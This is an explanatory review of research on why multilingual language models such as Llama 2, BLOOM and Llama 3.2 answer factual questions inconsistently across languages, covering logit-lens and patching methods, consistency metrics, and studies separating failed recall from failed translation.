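# Why multilingual language models answer differently by language despite shared internal representations

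## Shared representations and how they are detected

A multilingual language model is a computer program that learns from text in many languages and writes in any of them, using one set of learned numbers for every language. Such models still often answer the same question differently in different languages. In *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) asked BLOOM-3b, an openly released model, where the British politician David Cameron worked. Its top answer was London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian, a closely related language.

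It is puzzling that a model answers a question differently in different languages, because its internal processing should have much in common across them. Midway through processing, the numbers a model computes for a question and for its translation look much alike, as if the difference in language had largely dropped out. The divergence must then come from the parts of the model that languages do not share, from the conversion back into words, or from chance. The source affects whether we can say that the model has one answer that it sometimes garbles, or several answers. Moral and political questions have no answer key, so there is little other evidence to settle this.

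### From a question to an answer

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Much of this research uses Llama 2, a family of models from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the *hidden state*, which has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2 and 8,192 in the largest. These states pass through a stack of *layers*, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. Each layer computes an update from the hidden states of the token and all the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's hidden state.

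After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. A program then picks the next token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The program may always pick the most probable token, or it may *sample*, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. Sampling can produce different answers to the same question in the same language, so one English answer that differs from one Chinese answer does not establish a difference between languages.

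The first word of the answer comes directly from the hidden state at the last token of the question. Most of the methods below analyze that one position.

### The logit lens

Hidden states have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can apply the output step to a state from a middle layer. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced this technique, called the *logit lens*, in 2020. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, compare it to a print statement, which programmers insert to see a program's intermediate values.

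Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) made the best-known multilingual use of the logit lens in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. They gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word *fleur* without its translation. The last layer correctly ranked the Chinese character for "flower" highest. In the middle layers, the lens returned the English word "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

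When the lens shows the English word "flower", the hidden state at that layer lies closer to the output vector for "flower" than to the vector for the Chinese character. This does not show that the model has translated the question into English and is working on it there. Wendler and colleagues measured how far the hidden state points in directions that affect the output, on a scale where a typical output vector scores 100%. In the largest Llama 2 model, the figure stayed near 20% for the first 70 of 80 layers. The lens therefore does not detect much of what the state contains, perhaps including the context and the language to answer in.

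The logit lens also relies on an output matrix that training fits to the last layer, and the matrix may not mean the same thing fifteen layers earlier. A variant, the *tuned lens*, adds a small correction for each layer, trained to predict the final state from the intermediate one. Wendler and colleagues had a good reason not to use it, because the final state leads to a Chinese word and the training would tend to erase the English detour they were looking for. Both lenses can therefore mislead, in different directions.

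### Cosine similarity

The logit lens can only express a hidden state as words. *Cosine similarity* compares two hidden states directly, by treating them as arrows in a space of several thousand dimensions and measuring how closely their directions match. It is the dot product of the two states divided by the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

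In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 and a small BLOOM model the same factual questions in several languages and computed this value at every layer. Between English and the other languages, it rose to around 0.8 in the middle layers, even for a pair as distant as English and Arabic, and fell again in the final layers.

A similarity of 0.8 between two runs can reflect the type of question rather than a shared answer. Wang and colleagues showed this by comparing true translations with questions of the same type that have different answers (such as the capitals of two different countries) and with questions of entirely different types. In Llama 2, the unrelated questions became less similar at around layer 9, but the same-type questions stayed about as similar as true translations until layer 12, and in BLOOM until layer 15. Up to those layers, high similarity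 reflects the type of question, not the answer. Between layers 12 and 28 of Llama 2, the translations stayed similar while the same-type questions became less so. That gap is the evidence for a shared answer, and a study that reports only the similarity of translations has not provided it.

Measuring similarity at the last token can also inflate it in the early layers. Every question in that experiment ended with the equivalent of "The answer is:", and Llama 2 usually treats the colon as a separate token. The early-layer comparison was therefore usually between two identical colons, and similarity was high before the model had done much processing. Japanese and Chinese were exceptions because they use their own colon characters. BLOOM often merges the colon with the word before it, and its early similarity values were lower for that reason alone.

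### Interventions

Both methods so far only observe hidden states, which can contain information that the model never uses. An *intervention* changes a hidden state during a run and checks whether the answer changes. In the most common form, *activation patching*, the researcher copies a state from one run into another. A second form adds a vector to the state, as Lu and colleagues did to raise the share of right answers in Llama 3.2.

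Suppose a model answers a question correctly in English and wrongly in Swahili, and copying an internal state from the English run into the Swahili run corrects the answer. The copied state may have carried the answer, or only a signal such as "write in English" or "this is a quiz question". Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, designed an experiment to separate these cases. They collected sentences that a model translates well in one language pair and badly in another, and copied the last-token state from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. They then repeated this with states that could not contain the sentence: the state from a good run on another sentence, and the average state over all good runs. They also tried adding the difference between the average good state and the average bad one.

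In Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, patching transferred the output language first and the content one layer later. Where the good run translated into English, patching did almost nothing before layer 15. Qian and Scherrer scored the output's match with the correct English translation by counting overlapping characters and words. Patching raised that score by 8.0 points at layer 15 and by 28.5 at layer 16. A donor from an unrelated sentence raised it by almost the same amounts, 7.8 and 28.5, so the patch had delivered an instruction about language and no content. Content followed at layer 17. Where both runs translated into the same language, the right donor improved the output by 1.79 points at that layer, and a wrong-sentence donor worsened it by 2.35. In a multiple-choice reading test, made up of questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another, the right donor raised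 accuracy from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the wrong donor, accuracy stayed at 0.26, the level expected from guessing.

That reading test is striking, but its answers were the letters A to D in every language. A transferred "B" therefore shows that a choice can pass from one language's run to another's, but not that a concept can. The translation result is better evidence that concepts transfer, though the effect is small.

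Failed interventions also need careful interpretation. Qian and Scherrer used a technique that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features from a large dictionary, and could clearly distinguish closely related target languages in the later layers. But changing the last-token state did not make the model switch between those languages. The state contained the information, but the model's choice apparently did not depend on it at that position.

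### Three stages, and what became of the English middle

These methods give the same broad picture. The early layers process the input in a language-specific form and, among other things, assemble words from their pieces. The middle layers use a form that is largely the same for all languages. The last layers put the result into the words of the answer language, a stage known as the *language transition*. Wang and colleagues place its start at layer 28 of 32 in the smallest Llama 2 and at layer 19 in their BLOOM model. Up to that point, the correct answer rises in the logit lens's ranking both in English and in the question's language. After it, only the version in the question's language keeps rising.

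Wendler and colleagues found an early version of this pattern in the largest Llama 2 model as it translated single words into Chinese. Up to layer 40, the lens gave a nearly uniform distribution over all 32,000 tokens. The English word dominated from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word from layer 71. They proposed that the middle layers operate in a "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to those of other languages, because English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text. On this view, a French prompt never becomes an English sentence inside the model. Their interpretation was more cautious than the already popular one, that such models think in English and translate at the last moment.

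That was in early 2024, with toy tasks and essentially one family of models. Part of it has held up. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, repeated the word-translation test on Llama 2 and two more multilingual models, Aya-23 and Apertus. In all three, the language of the answer emerged mainly in the later layers. Qian and Scherrer found their order of events (an English signal, then content, then the final language) in Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1. Their donors for the English signal came from prompts that requested English, so the jump at layer 16 cannot by itself establish that English is the default. The argument for an English default also relies on the logit lens and on the finding that a switch to a specific other language took hold only around layer 24.

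The claim about English needs revising because its strength depends on the model. In BLOOM, whose training text was 31.3% English, Wang and colleagues found a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in the middle layers. In Bayazit and colleagues' test, English competed strongly with the right word in Llama 2, less strongly in Aya-23 and less still in Apertus.

The language that a model's middle layers appear to use also depends on the measuring method. Bayazit and colleagues applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a geometric method to the same hidden states. The geometric method fits one cluster of states per language in each layer and checks which cluster a new state resembles. On open-ended questions, the logit lens gave the most weight to English, while the tuned lens and the clusters favoured the language of the question. The methods disagreed most on moderately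 multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. A claim like "the model works in English" therefore depends on both the model and the measuring method, and older papers that rely on the logit lens alone probably overstate the role of English. How much of the middle layers' representation is shared across languages is a separate dispute.

### Measuring whether the answers agree

Researchers study a model's answers as well as its hidden states. *Cross-lingual consistency* is how often a model gives equivalent answers to the same question in different languages. Researchers compute it in several ways, and a model's rank can depend on which one they use.

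The oldest measure in this literature is the overlap of correct answers, from *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020). It is the number of facts the model gets right in both languages, divided by the number it gets right in at least one. For M-BERT, an early multilingual model, the highest overlap was 34%, between English and Dutch.

An invented example shows how to read such a figure. Of 100 facts, a model gets 80 right in English, 50 in Chinese and 45 in both.

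| | Right in Chinese | Wrong in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in English** | 45 | 35 |
| **Wrong in English** | 5 | 15 |

The model is right in both languages on 45 facts and in at least one on 85, so the overlap is 45/85, or 53%. If success in the two languages were independent, we would still expect 80% of the 50 facts it gets right in Chinese to be right in English too. That would give 40 facts right in both, 90 in at least one, and an overlap of 44%. The link between the languages accounts for the increase from 44% to 53%, and the rest comes from the model's accuracy in each language. The highest possible overlap is 50/80, or 62.5%, which would occur if every fact right in Chinese were also right in English.

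*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) followed OLMo-7B, a mostly English model, through its training and found that each language's overlap with English in correct answers rose and fell almost exactly with that language's own accuracy. This is expected, because once nearly everything the model gets right in the weaker language is also right in English, the overlap is little more than the ratio of the two accuracies. Even an overlap larger than it would be if correct answers in the two languages were statistically independent is weak evidence of sharing, because famous facts appear often in the texts of both languages and a model could learn them twice.

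The overlap also leaves out the 15 facts that are wrong in both languages, where the model may have given the same wrong answer or two different ones. Qi and colleagues devised *RankC* to include these facts. The model ranks a fixed set of candidate answers in each language. For each depth j, RankC takes the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common. It then averages these shares, with weights that shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) at each step down the list. The score for a pair of languages is the mean over all questions.

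Qi and colleagues use the original language of the film *The Godfather* as a worked example. The English ranking is Italian, English, Russian, and the Spanish ranking is Italian, Russian, English. The shares of answers the two rankings have in common among their top one, two and three are 1, 1/2 and 1. Weighting these by 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and adding them gives a score of 0.88. The agreement on Italian counts in full even though Qi and colleagues mark that answer as incorrect.

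With ten candidates, the top answer alone has a weight of 0.63, so a model that always gives the same first answer in two languages scores at least 63%. Qi and colleagues treat roughly that value as the mark of high consistency. But a model can also score 63% when its first answers match on only about 42% of the questions, if the rankings are otherwise as similar as possible. Two unrelated rankings of ten candidates would score about 16% on average, so the 25% that Qi and colleagues report for BLOOM-3b is only about 9 points above chance.

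RankC has been described as independent of accuracy. Its formula doesn't use the correct answer, but a model that is nearly always right in two languages will still score high.

RankC's practical weakness is that it requires a closed list of candidates. Wang and colleagues rejected it because it relies on next-token predictions, and both they and Liu and colleagues score the whole written answer instead. Liu and colleagues point out that "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo" both begin with the token "Ant", so two answers can match on the first token but name different cities. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) uses a simpler related measure, which counts how often the first answers match, whether or not they are true. Only this kind of measure works for questions without a right answer.

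These measures all compare languages two at a time. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) also reports *total consistency*, the share of facts that a model answers correctly in every language, and the share that it gets consistently wrong. On four-option questions in twelve languages, OLMo 2 7B got 1.7% of facts right in every language and 1.5% consistently wrong. Its accuracy was much higher, averaging 46.7% in the nine languages with the most resources and 37.5% in the other three. If the twelve languages were independent, though, fewer than one fact in ten thousand would be right in all of them. Total consistency is a harsh measure because it can never exceed the model's accuracy in its worst language.

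## Llama 2 answering the capital of Canada in Chinese

When a user asks Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, it answers Toronto, but the logit lens decodes the middle layers of the same run as the English word "Ottawa". Wang and colleagues use cases like this one to explain cross-lingual inconsistency. They propose that the model reaches the right answer in a form its languages share, then makes an error when converting it into Chinese. If so, repairing the last few layers should remove much of the disagreement between languages.

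### The questions and the models

Llama 2 generates text from left to right, so the experiment needed questions whose answer comes last. BMLAMA17, the dataset that Qi and colleagues published alongside RankC, often puts the answer in the middle of a sentence, and many of its questions have several right answers, such as which country borders France. Wang and colleagues therefore extracted a cleaner dataset from it, called KLAR, with 2,619 facts in each of 17 languages. The facts are grouped into 20 *relations*, or types of question, such as "capital" or "religion". OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote five English phrasings for each relation and translated them into the other 16 languages. The team checked the Chinese, Spanish and Japanese versions by hand, and the others by translating them back into English.

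More than half of KLAR's 2,619 facts are about geography, with 1,362 covering official languages, capitals and continents. The headline accuracy figures weight each relation equally, however, so the 35 questions about manufacturers count as much as the 602 about official languages.

The KLAR dataset has known faults. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, checked it by hand, found wrong reference answers, translation errors and missing languages, and rebuilt part of it against Wikidata. Some of the questions are also ungrammatical because the templates insert names without adjusting the words around them. One Spanish prompt has "la capital de Reino de los Países Bajos" where Spanish requires "del Reino", and a French one has "la capitale du Médine" for "de Médine". *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*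 (2025) argues that faults of this kind in MLAMA, an older dataset in the same family, make Llama 2 appear to know less in other languages than it does. Some of the gap between English and the other languages may therefore come from the questions. Researchers still use KLAR. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), for example, takes 1,742 facts from it.

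The two models are Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, from 2023, and BLOOM with 560 million parameters, from 2022. Both are small and old by 2026 standards. KLAR shares 12 languages with Llama 2 and 7 with BLOOM.

Llama 2 answered 81.4% of the questions correctly in English, 78.4% in Spanish and 53.9% in Chinese. The overlap of correct answers was 89% between English and Spanish and 62% between English and Chinese. Given those accuracies, the overlap between English and Chinese could not have exceeded about 66%, so Llama 2 answered correctly in English nearly every question that it answered correctly in Chinese. The disagreement consists almost entirely of the roughly 30% of questions that it answered correctly only in English, and an account of the model's layers has to explain why it failed on these in Chinese.

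### From the type of question to the answer

Wang and colleagues named the stages of recall by comparing translations of a question with questions of the same type and with unrelated questions. They call the layers from about 9 onwards "relation processing", since only the unrelated questions have separated from the rest there.

The model begins extracting the answer at the layer where its representations separate even for questions of the same type, such as those about the capitals of Canada and Spain, and continues until the language transition. In BLOOM, which has 24 layers, this stage lasts only about four layers, compared with sixteen in Llama 2.

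The Canada–Spain pair differs in country as well as answer, so its separation at layer 12 may show only that the state encodes which country the question names. Wang and colleagues did not run the better control of pairing questions that name different countries but have the same answer, such as the official languages of Austria and Germany. KLAR's 602 official-language questions should supply plenty of these pairs.

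The logit lens provides the evidence that the model has found the answer itself, because the ranking curves for the correct word also turn at layers 12 and 28. Two quite different measurements put the boundaries at the same layers, which is good support for the order of the stages, at least in these two models.

### How the wrong answer gets ahead

Wang and colleagues then drew the same curves for questions the models got wrong, adding a line for the wrong answer the model gave. In the middle layers, the curves look like those for questions the models got right, with the correct answer rising in both English and the language of the question. In the last layers, the wrong answer overtakes it. The researchers conclude that the models recall the fact correctly and that the errors arise in the transition.

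The overtaking is weaker evidence of a late mistake than it looks. The model ended up giving the wrong answer in these plots, so that answer must pass the correct one at some layer. It will also tend to pass late, whatever the cause, because Llama 2's middle layers line up with English words, and a Chinese word for Toronto has little chance to rise until Chinese words in general do. A mistake that began at layer 15 could produce the same crossing as one that began at layer 29.

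The argument therefore depends mostly on the other curve, the one for the correct English word in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues tracked "Ottawa" in English and in Chinese, and "Toronto" in Chinese, but they did not track "Toronto" in English. If it stayed close behind "Ottawa" throughout the middle layers, then the two cities were nearly tied well before Llama 2 had to produce Chinese.

A steeply falling average curve shows that the correct answer tends to move up, but not in how many failures the model had found it. For example, if the correct English word reached first place in the middle layers in five of ten failures and peaked at position 2,000 in the other five, its average position would be about 1,000. The average would be the same if the word stalled at position 1,000 in all ten, but then none of the errors would fit the account, instead of half.

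For that one has to look at single questions. Wang and colleagues plot eleven for Llama 2, one in each language other than English, and in these the correct English word does reach the top before the wrong answer overtakes. They say that this happens "often" and give no count. All eleven questions ask for a capital:

| Language | Capital of | Marked correct | Llama 2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Kingdom of the Netherlands | Amsterdam | The Hague |
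| Chinese | West Germany | Bonn | Berlin |
| Catalan | Rhineland-Palatinate | Mainz | Trier |
| Japanese | Arizona | Phoenix | Petersburg |
| Korean | Texas | Austin | Cambridge |
| Russian | Andalusia | Seville | Madrid |
| Ukrainian | Guyana | Georgetown | Gibraltar |
| Hungarian | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | Byzantium |
| Dutch | Vichy France | Paris | Vichy |
| French | Medina | Medina | Mecca |
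| Vietnamese | United Kingdom of Great Britain and Ireland | London | Belfast |

A few of these are hardly errors. Byzantium is an older name for Constantinople, and many people would answer Vichy for Vichy France. In the rest, Llama 2 names another real place, usually one with some connection to the place in the question, such as Trier, Madrid or Toronto. These look more like competing answers than bad translations, because a model that had the answer Ottawa and then translated it badly should produce a misspelt Ottawa or nonsense.

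In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) classified individual failures of Aya-23 and Llama 3.1 on a simpler task, translating single words. They counted a wrong answer as a translation failure if the logit lens had shown the right word, in any language but the source, at any of the last ten layers except the final one. By this test, translation accounted for more than half of the failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama 3.1. The test is lenient, since a single match at one layer in any of about 35 languages is enough. The task also doesn't require the model to recall a fact. Lu and colleagues made a comparable count for facts in Llama 3.2 and found that both failed recall and failed translation contribute.

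### Skipping the last layers

If the last layers lose the right answer, skipping them should help the model get more questions right. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing those layers with a single linear step, which they call a shortcut. The shortcut starts from the hidden state at layer 30 of Llama 2, or layer 21 of BLOOM.

To build it, they took questions that the model answers correctly and recorded the state *h*ₙ at the starting layer and the final state *h*_N. They also computed the *Jacobian* J, a large table that gives how much each number in the final state changes when one number in the earlier state changes slightly. For any one question, J·h + (*h*_N − J·*h*ₙ) is a straight-line approximation of the skipped layers, and it is exact when h equals *h*ₙ. Wang and colleagues averaged these approximations over 25 questions per relation to get one shortcut for each language:

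f(h) = β·W·h + b, where W is the average of J and b is the average of *h*_N − J·*h*ₙ.

The factor β corrects for the skipped layers rescaling their input to a standard size, which is known to make the derivative understate how far the final state should move. Wang and colleagues tried values of β from 0 to 5 and kept the most accurate one for each language. For Llama 2, these range from 1.00 for Vietnamese to 4.75 for Catalan. To answer a question, the program runs the model up to the starting layer, applies f, and passes the result to the usual output step.

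Average accuracy rose from 71.47% to 76.08% in Llama 2 and from 43.24% to 51.67% in BLOOM. Consistency, measured by the overlap of correct answers, rose from 70.44% to 75.52% in Llama 2 and from 54.16% to 60.32% in BLOOM. Fine-tuning, which trains the model itself further, did much worse with the same number of example questions. Llama 2 reached 72.26% and BLOOM fell to 31.73%.

This is the best evidence in the paper. The shortcut is one fixed map per language and cannot look up Canada, so when it gives the right city, the layer-30 state very probably already contained that city. On balance, the last layers of Llama 2 lost a recoverable right answer on about five in 100 questions.

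But the gain does not come mainly from the language transition. Llama 2 improved by 3.7 points even in English, where a model whose middle layers lean toward English has the least to convert. The other eleven languages improved by 4.7 points on average, and Spanish, Catalan, Hungarian and Dutch each improved less than English. BLOOM gained more in English than in any other language, 11.4 points against an average of 7.9. Something in the last layers lowers both models' accuracy in every language, and the shortcut recovers part of the loss. It narrowed Llama 2's gap between English and Chinese only from 27.5 points to 23.7, so most of that gap has another source.

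The starting layer supports the same conclusion. The transition in Llama 2 begins at layer 28, so the conversion is already under way when the shortcut begins at layer 30. Wang and colleagues tried every starting layer from 20 upwards, and none worked better. A linear step that started before the transition, when the answer should still be in its shared form, would have been a much stronger demonstration, but it evidently worked less well.

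The size of the gain is also a little uncertain. Wang and colleagues scored the shortcut on all of KLAR, including the questions they had used to build it, and they describe no separate set of questions for choosing β. BLOOM's largest improvement, from 18.73% to 55.73%, was on questions about continents, which have only a handful of possible answers. The constant b may have helped there simply by favouring the names of continents.

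### Whether "Ottawa" was there

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues tested whether a hidden state contained the right answer by decoding it directly. They took the logit lens's top token at layer 30 of Llama 2 and layer 20 of BLOOM, translated it with Google Translate, and compared the result with the correct answer. The average score was 13.93% for Llama 2 and 15.68% for BLOOM.

| Accuracy (%) | Unmodified model | Shortcut | Top token, translated |
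|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, English | 81.41 | 85.06 | 43.05 |
| Llama 2, Spanish | 78.44 | 81.16 | 28.42 |
| Llama 2, Chinese | 53.88 | 61.40 | 1.67 |
| Llama 2, Japanese | 63.05 | 70.45 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2, average of 12 languages | 71.47 | 76.08 | 13.93 |
| BLOOM, average of 7 languages | 43.24 | 51.67 | 15.68 |

These scores understate what the state contains. Even in the English row, where the answer needs no translation, the method misses about half of the questions that the model gets right. A single token is often only part of a name, and a translator can do little with the first piece of "Ottawa" or one character of its Chinese equivalent. Layer 30 is also too late, because the state has already started to turn into Chinese. Wang and colleagues reasonably attribute the low scores to the translation of single tokens and conclude that the shortcut is the better method. However, the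 experiment did not test the claim directly by reading whole answers out of layer 27, before the transition, and counting how many were right.

Even a good score on such a test would need interpreting, because the logit lens always ranks some token first, and a state that ranks "Ottawa" first may score "Toronto" almost as high. The researcher, not the model, calculates the ranking at layer 25. The model passes the state to the remaining layers, which may do more than translate. They may also add associations that Llama 2 learned from Chinese text, in which Toronto could well be the more prominent Canadian city. That is a guess, but it would explain why the wrong answers are so often real and related places. If so, "Ottawa" was the leading candidate partway through, but later layers could still change the answer.

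Later work supports both readings. von Rad and colleagues give two examples from the base model in their own study in which the English answer ranks high in the later layers while its equivalent in the other language never rises. In these cases the model fails to convert the answer into the other language, and no rival answer is needed to explain the error. Manev found that answers differed between languages in the newer models Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 4 and gpt-oss. He asked each question ten times per setting and compared the spread of answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Sampling alone would produce some difference. Capitals, which have one right answer, differed least between languages, at 0.13, and occupations, of which a person may have several, differed most, at 0.41.

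Manev also instructed Gemma 3, in English, to answer as a typical person from Bulgaria, Germany or Spain would. In eight of nine comparisons, its English answers moved closer to those it gives in the corresponding language. He concludes that the inconsistency comes at least partly from which answer the model selects. He deliberately included many questions with more than one valid answer, so the result applies only loosely to the question about Canada's capital, which has only one. But when a question has several valid answers, the middle layers may not hold a single answer for the last layers to lose.

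## Counting failed recall and failed translation in Llama 3.2

Averaged curves and eleven selected examples don't show how often the right answer appears inside a model but not in its output. Lu and colleagues counted such cases in Llama 3.2 3B, a 28-layer model that Meta released in September 2024. They classified a wrong answer as a failed translation if the right answer had appeared in English in the middle layers, and as a failed recall if it had not.

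### 477 facts in six languages

The dataset has 477 facts, each written in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, for a total of 2,862 entries. The facts cover ten relations with about 50 facts each, including currencies, religions, the colours of objects and the instruments that musicians play. OpenAI's o1 model proposed the facts and wrote the prompts in all six languages, and the researchers checked both by hand. Each prompt is an unfinished sentence, such as "Banana has a color of", and Llama 3.2 must supply the answer as the next token.

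Some faulty prompts passed the checks. The sample prompts for classifying animals in Japanese and Korean are complete sentences meaning "Elephants are classified biologically", with no gap for an answer. The Korean prompt about the *Iliad* asks for the language in which "Greek" was originally written. Wrong answers to these prompts don't show whether the model failed to recall a fact.

Llama 3.2 answered 508 of the 2,385 non-English prompts correctly (21.3%). Lu and colleagues applied the logit lens at layer 21, where the English answer typically reached the top rank in successful runs, and checked whether the top token matched the correct English answer.

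| Non-English prompts | English answer on top at layer 21 | English answer not on top |
|---|---|---|
| **Final answer right** | 385 (16.1%) | 123 (5.2%) |
| **Final answer wrong** | 407 (17.1%) | 1,470 (61.6%) |

In the paper, 21.7% of the 1,877 wrong answers are failed translations and 78.3% are failed recall, which is about 17% and 62% of all prompts. Late divergence does occur in this model, but it accounts for roughly one error in five.

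### How the count depends on the layer

The same test attributes 12% of errors to translation at layer 20 and 22% to 25% at layers 21 through 25. The share jumps to 51% at layer 26 and is 43% at layer 27.

The last two figures are doubtful. Llama 3.2's layers are numbered 0 to 27, so the lens at layer 27 shows roughly the answer the model is about to give. If the correct English word ranks first there, either the model gave the right answer in the wrong language or the matching rule counted a wrong token. The rule accepts any token that appears inside the correct answer. This lets the first piece of a long name count, but "a" would also match "mammal". The plateau between layers 21 and 25 is more reliable.

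Even there, the count of failed translations is probably too low. The English word did not rank first at layer 21 for 123 of the 508 correct answers. If those answers also passed through English, the test misses about a quarter of such cases. A similar miss rate among the errors would raise the share of failed translations from 22% to 29%.

Some answers may also have appeared in a language other than English. In their word-translation test of Llama 3.1 8B, Bafna and colleagues found that only 48.5% of the correct intermediate answers were in English. They also counted answers in other languages, which helps to explain why they attributed errors to failed translation more often. Failed translation accounted for a smaller share of errors when the model had trouble understanding the input. With Telugu source words, Aya-23 reached the right word at some layer in only about 25% of cases, and failed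 translation accounted for 17.5% of errors.

### Facts the model gets wrong in English too

A wrong answer in Korean is an inconsistency only if the model answers the same question correctly in another language. On the half of the data that Lu and colleagues set aside for testing, Llama 3.2 got 61.3% of the English prompts right and 20.1% of those in other languages.

They also plot a consistency score, the share of facts that the model gets right in both of two languages, but the two accuracies alone limit how common each kind of failure can be. Of every 100 non-English prompts, at least 41 must ask for facts that the model gets right in English but wrong in the other language, and at most 39 for facts that it gets wrong in both. The true numbers are probably close to these limits, because Llama 2 nearly always answered correctly in English when it did so in Chinese.

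So up to half of the errors may not be inconsistencies, and most of those are presumably in the failed-recall group. Excluding them raises the share of late failures. If all 17 late failures per 100 prompts concern facts that the model gets right in English, they make up about two in five of the inconsistencies, or about half after correcting for missed cases. Failed translation is therefore clearly a minority of this model's errors and probably a minority of its inconsistencies.

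Comparing each wrong answer with the model's English answer to the same question would show whether recall or translation failed. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of regional knowledge, makes this comparison for 23 models. It separates questions a model gets wrong in both languages from those it gets right only in English and those it gets right only in the original language. The last group would not exist if the model reached every answer through English, unless the questions were poorly translated.

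"Failed recall" also covers facts that the model never stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates failures to store a fact from failures to retrieve a stored one. In Google's Gemma 3 family, storage failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one, while retrieval failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, is near the small end of that range, so some of its 62% are probably storage failures. But the facts tested are mostly well known, and the model's 61% accuracy in English rules out storage failures as the whole explanation.

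### Why the answer gets lost late

Llama 3.2 might recall the answer in English but fail to give it in another language because it cannot translate the word. To test this, Lu and colleagues asked it to translate the expected answers directly, with prompts such as "Please translate this word into Spanish. Word: mammal, Translation:". The model got 56.1% right.

They contrast this with the 21.3% accuracy in recall, which exaggerates the difference because a recall prompt requires the model to find the answer as well as translate it. A fairer comparison uses only the 792 prompts where the English answer was the top prediction at layer 21, of which the model translated 385, or 48.6%. It therefore translates an answer it has found almost as often as it translates a word on request, though the words it finds may be easier ones.

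On English prompts, the model gave a wrong final answer in 19% of the cases where the right answer led at layer 21. These prompts required no translation, so some right answers are lost after layer 21 for another reason. The linear shortcut's gains in English suggested the same for Llama 2.

The team then compared the model components used in the two tasks. Each layer has an *attention* part, made up of several *heads* that move information between tokens, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each token's state separately. They added random noise to the subject of the prompt, restored one component at a time to its value without the noise, and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability this recovered. In the late layers, restoring an MLP recovered 9.82% on average, and restoring an attention head recovered 2.74%.

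The late MLPs do most of the conversion in both recall and translation, but their activity in the two tasks had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model uses a partly different and worse pathway in recall. The similarity is difficult to interpret without a baseline, since the two kinds of prompt also differ in wording and in the language of the instruction. Their intervention provides stronger evidence.

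### The translation vector

The idea is to find what distinguishes a translation run from a recall run and add it to the recall run. Suppose that the last token's state is roughly a sum of three parts: the answer it carries, the task in progress, and everything else about the prompt. Averaging over many prompts smooths out the details of each one. If the translation prompts and the recall prompts concern the same answers, subtracting one average from the other should cancel the answers and leave mainly the difference in task. With T for the translation prompts and C for the recall prompts, the *translation vector* at layer ℓ is

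Δ(ℓ) = mean of *h*(ℓ) over T − mean of *h*(ℓ) over C.

During a recall run, the program adds a vector Δ to the last token's state *h* at one layer. Lu and colleagues used the same vector for all languages and relations. They built it from 40% of the data, tried it at layers 21 to 27 on another 10%, and tested the best layer, 21, on the remaining half.

The *conversion rate* is the share of prompts with the right English answer at layer 21 that also end with the right final answer. It rose from 39.56% to 67.74% on average across the five languages, weighted equally. Chinese strongly affects these averages because its rate rose from 0% to 67.24%. With all prompts pooled, the rate started at 49.45%, and Lu and colleagues report a gain of 18 points. The gain was still nearly 17 points when they left out answers spelt the same in English, such as "Paris" in French.

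The cancellation is imperfect because the translation prompts contain the English answer, while in most recall runs the model had not found it. The difference may therefore include a push towards common answers such as "mammal" as well as the task signal. Lu and colleagues observed that the vector increased the number of correct English answers at layer 21, which a signal affecting only translation should not do. They suggest that the vector makes the model less confused, since the top token before the intervention was often nonsense such as "WHAT".

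### Why the answer never surfaces

For the larger group of errors, Lu and colleagues looked at an earlier step. In a typical successful run on "The official religion in Thailand is", the lens's top word at the last position is first "religion" and then "Buddhism". At layer 16, the relation word ("religion" in this example) was on top in 43.30% of English runs and 32.65% of non-English runs. These figures include close synonyms, which GPT-4o rated for similarity.

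This difference can explain only part of the problem. At layer 21, the right English answer ranked first for 56% of English prompts and 29% of prompts in other languages, a gap of 27 points. The relation word accounts for at most 11 of those points, assuming each missing relation word led to one wrong answer. English prompts also produced the right answer more often than they produced the relation word at layer 16, so the word evidently doesn't have to appear there for the model to answer correctly.

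A test of attention heads also supports this account. For each relation, the team found the five heads that matter most with English prompts and switched them off for prompts in other languages. Runs that had been right got much worse, so the model uses some of the same heads across languages. Runs that had been wrong hardly changed, which suggests that these heads were contributing little to them. This is partly expected, because a run that never found the right answer can't get much worse.

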